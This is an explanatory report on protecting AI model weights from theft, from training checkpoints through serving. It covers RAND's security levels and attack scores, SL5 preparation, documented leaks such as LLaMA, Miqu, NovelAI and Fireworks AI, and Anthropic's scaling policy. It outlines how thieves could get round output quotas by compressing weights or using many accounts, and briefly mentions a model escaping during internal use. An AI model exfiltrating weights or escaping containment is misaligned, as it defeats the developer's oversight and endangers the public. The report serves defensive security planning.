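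Abilities don't grow so evenly. When Meta planned Llama 3, it found that accuracy on a test follows an S-shaped curve as a model gets better at predicting text. The score stays near the level of guessing, climbs steeply and then flattens out. Meta fitted this curve to smaller and older models and used it to forecast Llama 3 405B's score on the ARC Challenge test. The forecast was only slightly too low.

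A developer could try to forecast scores on tests of hacking or biology in the same way, and have its security ready before those scores rise steeply. The forecast would be less reliable for a checkpoint in the middle of a run, because Meta's method compares models that have finished training. Tests at intervals during training, which Anthropic's scaling policy has included, could correct the forecast.

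Llama 3 405B gained some abilities only near the end of pre-training, when Meta used about 800 billion tokens to increase the length of text the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Meta then gradually reduced the size of the adjustments to the model's weights to zero while training it on more high-quality data. It averaged several checkpoints from this last phase to make the final base model. Each was presumably almost as good as the average, so a developer that guarded only the final file would leave several close substitutes unprotected.

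Post-training produces more versions. Meta did six rounds of it, and after each round it had several models answer prompts for human raters. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained specialist models from a single base checkpoint, in fields such as mathematics and programming, and used their answers to train the final model. Models trained on those answers were at first slightly weaker than the specialists, but further training closed the gap. For a while, the best version for a particular task may be one that the developer never intends to release.

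### The cost of finishing a stolen base model

Someone who steals a base model needs only post-training to turn it into a finished one. Published figures for the compute this takes vary widely. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took 5,000 chip-hours out of nearly 2.8 million. DeepSeek then used the same base to make R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the additional training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, including an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero.

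Figures for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, show a similar difference between ordinary and reasoning versions. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the chip-hours for each stage.

| Model | Shared base, chip-hours | Post-training, chip-hours | Post-training compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,783,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
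| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,783,000 | 147,000 | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 1,121,000 | 7,000 | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1,121,000 | 97,000 | 9% |

(The Olmo base already includes a first round of post-training that both versions share, so the true shares are slightly higher.)

By these numbers, a thief who steals a good base model avoids more than 90 percent of the cost of the final runs. The remaining work can also be quick. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), post-training the 32B model took about nine days.

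However, post-training has been growing. For V3.2, DeepSeek spent more than 10 percent as much on post-training as on pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in small-scale experiments that the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. The maker of the coding tool Cursor says it spent more on post-training its Composer 1.5 model than was spent on pre-training the base model, according to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026). If leading developers do the same, a stolen base model will represent a smaller share of the investment in the finished product, and a thief will need more chips to complete it.

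The cost of the final runs also excludes the experiments that led to them. For Olmo 3, tests, failed attempts and other development work took 82 percent of all computing time, and over 91 percent in every stage of post-training. Someone who steals a base model benefits from the pre-training experiments without paying for them. But a thief who has to develop a post-training method alone could easily spend ten times the cost of the final run. Published methods such as DeepSeek's reduce this expense, as would stealing the developer's own methods.

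A base model can also stay useful longer than the products built on it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and improved its models for 18 months through post-training alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* is consistent with this, since it reports that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A thief with enough skill and chips could likewise have kept improving an old base model. The argument that stolen models soon lose their value is therefore weaker for a base model held by a capable rival.

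### Unfinished models and finished ones

A base model usually has no trained refusals for a thief to remove, but it is awkward for an amateur to use because it continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. A developer may make a version for its own tests that has helpfulness training but no refusal training, and this version is easier to use. Since a thief can usually remove refusals anyway, stealing such a version mainly saves time.

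Most thieves would still do best to take the fully post-trained weights, which they can run at once without a team of researchers or a large training cluster. Post-training also adds much ability. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test rose from about 55 percent to 90 percent. A criminal group that stole the base model would have missed this gain, though a rival laboratory or a well-equipped state might have been able to reproduce it.

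This is a good reason to concentrate the strongest protection on nearly finished models. It doesn't justify waiting for release, because developers usually test the finished weights and use them internally first.

The possibility that an unfinished checkpoint could be stolen complicates the decision about when to strengthen security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes adding protections when tests find that a model has dangerous abilities, and using forecasts to prepare those protections in advance. But a test of an unfinished checkpoint may understate the danger, because a capable thief could complete the training. To judge the risk of such a theft, the developer has to estimate what the model could do after good post-training.

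### Keeping track of the copies

A developer can't protect copies it has forgotten, so its inventory should cover the numbered checkpoints of the main run, the late checkpoints that were averaged, the specialist models, the candidates from each round of post-training, and any copies on testers' machines. It should also include live replicas and backups in the memory or on the disks of training machines.

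Encryption suits stored checkpoints well, because nobody needs to read them until the run resumes. It also protects the data on discarded drives, which may include part of a model in a system like ByteDance's. On another Meta run, with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues counted 30 interruptions from faulty solid-state drives. Encryption does less against an intruder who controls the software that restarts the run, since that software must be able to get the key. Shah and colleagues also want to limit the number of people who can access the weights on their own, by giving researchers secure interfaces for their everyday work.

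A developer doesn't have to delete checkpoints to save space. If Meta had saved a full checkpoint of Llama 3 405B every 30 minutes for 54 days and kept them all, it would have had about 2,600 copies, which would have filled only 6 percent of Tectonic. A developer also has good reason to keep some older checkpoints, because it may need a clean copy from before faulty hardware silently corrupted the numbers in a run. Salpekar and colleagues report that finding the cause of such corruption took anywhere from several hours to several days. Keeping three days of half-hourly checkpoints and one from each week would leave about 150 copies.

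If the checkpoints were all in the same store, deleting the other 2,450 would reduce the risk by less than it seems, because a thief who gets in needs only one good copy. Deletion helps more when it removes the last copy from a place with weaker protection, such as a test server or an old backup. If each copy has its own encryption key, the developer can destroy the key to make every backup of that copy unreadable, including those it has lost track of. If each copy has its own watermark, investigators who later find a stolen model can use the inventory to find where it came from.

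## RAND's security levels in training and in use

Once a developer knows where its copies are, it has to decide how well to protect them, and against whom. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that lists 38 ways to steal weights, provides much of the vocabulary for that decision. It sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level for each.

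RAND drew on published evidence and on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in security. The rest included government security specialists, industry security experts, former AI company employees and two insider-threat specialists. Several developers had promised to match their security to the dangers of their models but hadn't said which measures they would take. RAND wanted to give them and governments a common language for such measures. By then at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked.

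### Five classes of attacker

| Class of operation | Roughly comparable to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3 |
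| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can carry out operations in two of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they save OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. If a foreign government makes a particular model one of those priorities, the developer may need SL5 instead of SL4, even though it faces the same agency.

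RAND is less confident about security at the top of the scale. It says that a system at SL4 should "likely" stop most OC4 operations, but only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most OC5 operations. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND offers its lists of measures as rough benchmarks and warns against treating them as a complete standard.

A company can also have different security levels in different places. If it protects its production servers to SL4 but leaves a training backup at SL1, a thief who finds the backup needs to defeat only SL1 protections.

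### What the scores mean

The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 attacks, which RAND groups into nine categories. They gave scores from 1 to 5, each covering 20 percentage points: a 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND showed them the provisional results, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue about them. These are some of the final scores:

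| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a prompt to make the system run harmful code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Finding another, less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with the AI software a company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Going through a supplier with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
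| Reaching an isolated network by digital means | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the score isn't the chance that someone steals them. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, the plan works only 34 percent of the time. Repeated attempts raise the odds. An attack with a 10 percent chance of success gets a score of 1, but ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

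RAND used the scores to decide which measures belong at which level. A defence against a particular attack enters the scale at the first level whose attackers score above 1. In nine rows of the full table, only state operations score above 1, so a company that expects only criminals and insiders could leave those attacks aside. (The report's text counts eight such attacks and its summary about a dozen.)

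The scores are better for ranking attacks than for calculating probabilities. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects that its scores may be too low, since the most advanced operations rarely become public.

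The scores are also more than two years old. RAND said several attacks, including tricking staff, could change very quickly. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the report's lead author, Nevo, warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. The 2024 scores for amateurs and small criminal groups may therefore be the most out of date.

### Storage, access and insiders

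RAND's benchmarks cover five settings: training, research on large trained models, internal deployment, public use through an API, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. A model can be in any of the first three without being released.

The storage rules get stricter with each level. At SL2, a developer keeps weights only on servers, not laptops, and either blocks stray copies or regularly searches for them. At SL3, it keeps them in a few central places, perhaps one each for training, research and production. Researchers can't make copies themselves, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy.

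At SL4, the developer moves the weights to physically separate systems whose hardware limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests an annual limit of about 5 percent of the model's size. For the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 405B, that averages 10 kilobits per second. The limit applies only at the boundary of the protected system, so training machines inside it can still exchange the full model at high speed and save checkpoints as often as needed.

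From SL3 upwards, even authorised staff can't simply open the weight files. RAND describes three ways for them to work with a model:

- They can use functions that the security team has checked. This is harder than it sounds, because someone can call a function that returns a single weight until they have the whole model.
- They can run any code they like on a system that limits its output. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher.
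- They can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

At 1 gigabyte a month, one researcher would need 67 years to copy the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 405B. If a thief could compress the model to 58 gigabytes without ruining it, one researcher would need almost five years. An intruder who controlled 50 researchers' accounts could copy the compressed model in about five weeks. RAND anticipated compression and advised developers to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size.

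RAND's SL5 benchmark is less strict on this point. It allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, so the compressed model could leave within two months. Several people must review each transfer, which should catch an obvious theft. A limit based on the size of a compressed model would still be safer than a fixed number of gigabytes, especially as compression improves.

RAND also limits the number of people with each kind of access. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code with limited output, up to 50 may work on the isolated network, and up to 20 may copy the weights. Some of the experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

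RAND's benchmarks first cover insider threats at SL3. At this level, the developer checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Staff therefore need to know what to report and to whom. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone.

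Loyal employees can be a risk too. RAND points out that a spy can pretend to represent almost anyone and adapt the story to the target's beliefs. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, might help someone who claims to be trying to slow it down.

### Why researchers need broader access than customers

Customers need only a model's answers, so a narrow interface can separate customers from the weights. At SL4, RAND recommends special hardware that can't run arbitrary code for this interface. It also recommends confidential computing, in which the chip protects the decryption key and runs only approved programs.

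Training needs much broader access. The training software reads and changes every weight, and researchers keep rewriting it to try new methods. Other researchers examine the weights directly to learn how a model works or why it fails. RAND notes that popular tools for this research and for debugging give users full access to the weights, so the tools don't meet any of the three SL3 options.

For SL5, RAND proposes different protections for training and use. It expects developers to train models on completely isolated networks, then load the finished weights into sealed hardware modules. A module could run or fine-tune the model but never output its weights, and it would be the only storage device allowed to leave the isolated network. Developers would use these modules to serve customers and their own staff.

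RAND knew of no such module in 2024. In *AI Security Priorities*, published two years later, the experts ranked building such a module eighth among the field's most important tasks, and confidential computing fourth. Some of the paper's authors have declared commercial interests, mainly in testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems rather than in building the modules.

Isolating a training cluster from outside networks can compensate for broad internal access. If the cluster is connected to an ordinary office network instead, neither isolation nor a narrow interface protects the weights.

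### Which stage is more exposed

*CloakLM* argues for worrying more about serving than about training. According to the paper, training takes place in a few tightly managed clusters with fairly uniform equipment. When developers serve a model from rented machines, they control the software but often not the building, the cables or the neighbouring computers.

The paper describes three ways to exploit this. Another customer of the same cloud company could reach the chips' memory over a shared network. Another customer's chip could read that memory over the high-speed links between chips. Someone inside the building could attach a device to the connection between a server's processor and its AI chips. None of these attacks would require breaking into the developer's own software.

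*CloakLM* doesn't measure how often thieves succeed at either stage, and it leaves defences for training to future work. But it is right that developers usually have less control over the sites where models are served. RAND likewise doubts that an ordinary cloud service could meet SL4.

RAND didn't score training and serving separately, but its scores suggest that which stage is more exposed depends on the attacker. Amateurs and opportunists have a better chance against a serving system because they can reach it. RAND scores them 2 and 3 for attacks that use a prompt to run harmful code, and they normally can't send a prompt before release. Dishonest employees of a cloud company and intruders on its network also have more opportunities during serving, when copies of the model are in more places.

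The developer's own staff, and anyone who bribes or impersonates them, have better opportunities to steal a model during training and research, when people need the broadest access. Tampering with AI software is probably also more dangerous before release, because researchers often add new packages, while a developer can freeze the software that serves customers and check it thoroughly. RAND thought popular AI software would probably fail a strict SL4 review because it depends on so many other packages.

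States can attack a model in training or in use, and their choice depends largely on whether the training cluster is isolated. RAND gives standard state operations a score of only 2 for reaching an isolated network, so they would probably find a serving system easier to attack. Top-priority operations score 4, so isolation alone wouldn't keep them out. If the cluster is connected to the company's office network, a state may prefer to attack during training, when it can get in through an employee's account and steal the model months before customers have access.

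### Years of preparation

RAND thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These included centralising copies, reducing the number of people with access and setting up insider threat programmes. But RAND considered SL5, the level meant to protect against the most capable states, impossible in 2024 and estimated that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and put in place.

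The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

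The draft's main example is a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would get a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than selling access to it. The draft therefore describes an isolated network for training, research and internal deployment, with no systems open to the public. The developer would need this protection even if it never released the model.

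Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility. Only tested and signed code can run there, and hardware limits the flow of data out. Any experiments that an AI model designs and runs take place outside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the limit on data works only if a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

The buildings must follow parts of the American government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have shielding against radio signals, double-door entrances, no wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes require them. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. A company can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre to this design.

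Chips may take even longer. The draft calls for chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or has physical access to the hardware. Chip makers must design in these features before manufacturing starts, so developers need to ask for them years ahead. Current chips have some of these features, but their makers don't claim that the chips protect against physical attacks.

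Some problems remain unsolved. Two enclaves can't have a direct network connection, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. The group is also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

If theft risk begins with training, developers must count these preparation times back from the first dangerous checkpoint. If that checkpoint appears m months into a training run and the necessary protection takes L months to put in place, the developer must start work L − m months before the run begins. For example, if the checkpoint appears after two months and SL5 takes six months to activate, the developer must start activating it four months before training. If the developer is starting from nothing and needs five years to reach SL5,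 it must begin almost five years before training.

A developer can make a useful forecast a few months ahead by testing smaller models, as Meta did for Llama 3. This isn't possible for a model five years away, because nobody has designed it yet. The developer therefore has to prepare the buildings and chips before it knows which model will need them, and use later forecasts to decide when to activate the full protection. Preparing too early wastes money, but if the developer prepares too late, someone may already have copied the weights.

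As a partial remedy for bad forecasts, Nevo proposes that the American government build small, highly secure sites that could run models but not pre-train them. In an emergency, models that turn out to be critical only after training could be moved there. The move would come too late if someone had already stolen the model during training. Nevo also wants full-scale SL5 data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

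### The levels developers have reached

Public estimates of developers' current security are scarce and imprecise. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most AI companies at SL2 or SL3. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart said that leading companies were not protected against states that made them a priority target, and were not on track to have the option of SL5.

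In the essay, Nevo agrees that protection against the most capable states was still years away, and criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. DeepMind's security may have been better than its plan required. Anthropic's scaling policy refers to SL4 as a recommendation, which doesn't show what level the company has reached.

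Thiergart and Nevo both campaign for stronger security, and their statements are expert judgments, not published audits. But they agree that no leading developer had reached SL5. The lower end of the forum's estimate would be more worrying for training, because RAND's SL2 benchmark doesn't cover insiders.

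## Leaks on record: LLaMA, Miqu, NovelAI and Fireworks AI

RAND's scores are expert estimates of how well a theft might go. Four known incidents provide more direct evidence. In each, outsiders gained access to at least some weights that the owner meant to keep private.

| Incident | Status of the model | Who had copies | How the weights got out | Would a release gate have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
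| LLaMA, March 2023 | Shared with approved researchers | Meta and the researchers | Someone posted the files online | Only if it covered sharing with researchers |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Shared with a few early customers | Mistral and those customers | A customer's employee posted a compressed copy | Only if it covered early customers |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | In public use, with private weights | NovelAI and presumably its cloud host | An intruder broke into the company's repositories | Probably not |
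| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Unknown, possibly still in training | Fireworks and its customers | Intruders misused internal credentials and broke in through a cloud provider | Not if the models were still in training |

### LLaMA: files for researchers

Meta announced LLaMA, a predecessor of Llama 3, on February 24, 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta wanted outside researchers to study how such models work and why they fail, so it offered them the model files instead of an API. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply, and Meta decided case by case.

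A week later, on March 3, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to all four models. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The files totaled about 235 gigabytes. Training the largest model had taken Meta roughly a million chip-hours.

Meta sent takedown notices, but it couldn't recall the copies. Within another week, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. The LLaMA models were base models, so they had no trained refusals to remove. In July 2023, Meta published their successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

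Sharing files with many people is risky even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If each of n recipients independently has a chance p of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is 1 percent for 10 recipients, about 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. By July 2023, Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA, although many came after the leak.

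A release gate that applied only to general release would not have covered LLaMA. A broader gate, covering any transfer of weights to outsiders, would have required Meta to test the models before sharing them, but they might well have passed. By Meta's own measurements, the version with 13 billion weights was better on most tests than GPT-3, a model OpenAI had been selling access to for more than two years, so testers would have had little reason to consider LLaMA unusually dangerous. Meta could have prevented this leak by keeping the files on its own servers, but that would have made some of the research harder or impossible.

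### Miqu: a customer's copy

On January 28, 2024, an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only through an API. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model.

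Mensch said Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. It had finished pre-training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model, in September 2023, about four months before the weights leaked. Mistral had never offered the weights for download, but if the model was an early version of Mistral Medium, as many users suspected, the public could already buy access to something similar.

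The leaked files were compressed. The largest used between 5 and 6 bits per weight and took up just under 50 gigabytes, about a third of the model's normal size. Hobbyists soon converted the files back to a standard format so they could fine-tune the model. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, further training repaired heavily compressed models, which suggests that a thief could repair a much smaller copy in the same way.

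Mensch also said that Mistral had watermarked the model, but he didn't reveal whether the watermark had helped identify the customer. The watermark could not get the files back, and on the model's Hugging Face page Mensch only suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

As with LLaMA, a check before general release would have come too late, because Mistral had already given the files to customers. The files' security then depended on each customer's staff and computers. Mistral could have kept control by running the model for these customers itself or, had the technology existed, by supplying it in the kind of sealed module RAND proposes.

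### NovelAI: a break-in at a running service

NovelAI, an American company that started with software for writing stories, launched an image generator for its subscribers on October 3, 2022. On October 6, an intruder broke into the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and into other repositories. By the next day, tens of gigabytes of the company's files were circulating online, including the image generator's weights.

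In its announcement, NovelAI mentioned the loss of software and source code. Users soon established that the leaked weights were genuine by giving the model the same prompt and random starting number as the paid service and getting almost the same picture. NovelAI had built its generator on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model with only about a billion weights, so the stolen version ran on a home graphics card. Hobbyists then blended it into their own models, which spread its abilities further.

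The NovelAI leak is the only one of the four in which the model was certainly in public use at the time. But the intruder got in through the company's repositories, not through the service subscribers used, and NovelAI would have needed those repositories even without a launch. The launch three days earlier may have attracted the intruder, but that is little time to plan and carry out a break-in, and the intruder may already have had access.

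A release gate could have delayed the launch but would have left the files where they were. Stronger protection for the public service would not have helped much either. The case fits an attack on RAND's list in which the attacker finds a copy less secure than the main one.

### Fireworks AI: incomplete weights

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train their own versions. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Fireworks first announced that the intruder had reached API keys and other secrets that some customers had stored for testing models. At that point it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or training data.

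Fireworks revised this account on November 9, after the security firm Palo Alto Networks helped it investigate. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks now wrote that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. David describes the last item as incomplete model weights.

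The company also disclosed a second break-in. On October 23, attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a report reprinted by Claims Journal, that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Both break-ins took place in October, and the fuller disclosure came in November.

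Fireworks does not appear to have explained what "incomplete" means or named the models' owners, so the public evidence doesn't settle whether these models were unreleased. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the update, translates the word as "unfinished", which suggests checkpoints from models still in training. If so, this would be the clearest public case of outsiders accessing weights before a release. But the English word could equally describe an incomplete set of files from a finished model. Developers usually split a large model into many files, and an intruder with only some of them might not be able to run it.

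Even a complete copy might have been less valuable than the weights of a leading closed model. Customers use Fireworks mainly to run and adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the affected models were adapted from open-weight ones, only the customer's changes were secret.

Such changes can be very small. In low-rank adaptation, a common way of fine-tuning, the developer leaves a layer's original table of weights, W, as it is and trains two narrow tables, A and B. The adapted layer uses

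W′ = W + BA

For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W contains about 67 million weights. If A and B are 16 numbers wide, together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. At that ratio, the changes to a model with 70 billion weights would take up about half a gigabyte, which a thief could send in less than 8 minutes at 10 megabits per second. Limits on outgoing data that would protect a full-size model for months would therefore do little to protect a customer's adaptation. It isn't known whether the weights in the Fireworks breach were of this type.

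The intruders may have been looking for access credentials rather than weights. David reports that Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. This crime, known as LLMjacking, pays quickly because the victim is billed for the computing. According to Greig, investigators at Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A group looking for credentials could still come across weights.

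The best-known customers have reported other kinds of losses. Uber lost data from driver's licences, and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost chat transcripts. *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque* (Lazzaroni, 2026) explains that the coding company Cursor lost records of its AI agents' work. Cursor could use these records to train models, so the intruder obtained possible training data for a future model. Some of the records contained unmasked credentials, which the intruder used to access Cursor's internal tools and source code archives.

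Afterwards, according to 杨, Fireworks disabled some functions customers used to upload and download datasets, and moved certain training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. These measures protect training, and customers needed them whether or not they planned to release anything. A customer that had promised to test its model before release would still have had its checkpoints on Fireworks' machines.

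### Leaks and thefts

In 2024, RAND counted one or arguably two leading models as leaked, and LLaMA and Miqu are the obvious candidates. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Both statements can be true if theft means taking files one has no right to hold. Meta had approved the researchers who received LLaMA, and Mistral had given Miqu to a customer, whose employee leaked it. The customer was allowed to have the weights but not to publish them. The same was probably true of whoever first passed on LLaMA, although that person's identity isn't public. Someone who wants to know how often hackers or spies succeed can reasonably exclude such cases.

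The distinction between leaks and break-ins matters more for choosing defences than for judging the wider danger. A criminal who downloads a leaked model can do as much with it as one who breaks in to copy it. But encryption and guarded networks, which are meant to stop intruders, don't stop a recipient who has both the files and the key. To prevent such leaks, a developer has to share the files with fewer people or not at all.

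The NovelAI leak is harder to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report*, because an intruder took weights that the company had kept private. Bengio and colleagues may have left the case out because their subject is general-purpose AI and NovelAI's model only made pictures. They may also have wanted the company to confirm the loss of weights, which its announcement didn't specifically mention. In either case, their finding is best read as being about large general-purpose models, not as evidence that nobody has ever stolen a model.

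The Fireworks breach happened after their cut-off date. It is the closest known case to a confirmed theft in 2026, although "affected" could mean that the intruders had access to the weights but didn't necessarily copy them. No leading developer is known to have confirmed a theft of its own weights that year. The year's other prominent incidents were the distillation campaigns, which copied models' answers rather than their weights, and a July breach at Hugging Face, in which intruders reached internal datasets and credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

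### Why the record is short

LLaMA and Miqu both leaked without a general release, which supports the claim that the risk of theft exists before one. They are weaker evidence that the risk begins with training, because Meta and Mistral had deliberately sent the files to other organisations. Only the Fireworks breach may have involved models in training, and it happened at a company that hosts other developers' work. None of the four incidents is known to have started in a leading developer's training cluster.

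The lack of publicly known thefts from training clusters could mean that the clusters are well protected, that few people have tried to steal from them, or that successful thieves kept quiet. The public knows about LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI because somebody posted the weights online. An intelligence agency or a rival company would have good reason to keep stolen weights secret, since publishing them would alert the victim and give away the advantage. Leaks by enthusiasts are therefore much easier to see than espionage, which makes the known incidents a biased sample.

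The bias can be large. Take the earlier example of 20 valuable models, or 480 model-months. If thefts happen at a monthly rate r and each has a chance q of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them is

exp(−480qr)

If only one theft in ten comes to light, the highest plausible monthly rate rises from the earlier 0.6 percent to about 6 percent. At that rate, thieves would steal slightly more than half of all such models within a year. The lack of known thefts would therefore be compatible with anything from no thefts to a great many.

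Other breaches at leading developers show that such delays are realistic. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from a newspaper. The former Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, according to prosecutors. Google didn't discover this until around the end of 2023, by which time the engineer had copied hundreds of files. They concerned the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights.

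An honest early statement can be wrong. Fireworks had no evidence of access to customers' models when it published its first notice, but a month later it reported that the breach had affected some of them. Fireworks also had customers to inform, and some of them had to inform others. Uber, for example, filed notices with state attorneys general. A developer whose own unreleased model weights were stolen might have no customers to warn. In that case, the public would learn of the theft only if the developer chose to disclose it, someone leaked the news to the press, or the law required a report.

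## Anthropic's scaling policy: from security before training to published risk reports

A release gate would have done little to prevent most of these leaks. In September 2023, six months after LLaMA leaked, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which it promised to have its security ready before it trained a dangerous model, not just before it released one. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and no longer contains the original promise.

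### Containment and deployment

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) divided the catastrophic risks of AI into two kinds. It used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Deployment risks come from customers or the company's own staff using a model. Containment risks "arise from merely possessing a powerful AI model". Anthropic's examples were a thief who uses a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes during internal use.

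METR made much the same argument 16 months later in its essay on dangers before deployment. The organization, then called ARC Evals, had also advised Anthropic on the policy.

The policy required Anthropic to have containment measures in place before it stored a model's weights, and deployment measures before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company. Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its leading model at the time, was at ASL-2, which called for protection against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was for models that, in the wrong hands, would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe. At that level, criminals and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states should be unable to do so without significant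 expense.

Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security in place before training a model that needed it. This kind of rule, a security gate, bars a company from training, storing or using a model until stated protections against theft are ready. Nevo, Lahav and others advised on the measures while working on their RAND report.

Anthropic only sketched ASL-4, under which model theft should be prohibitively expensive even for a state helped by a significant number of employees and the model itself. The company expected that meeting this requirement would take new research and several years of planning.

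### Tests during training

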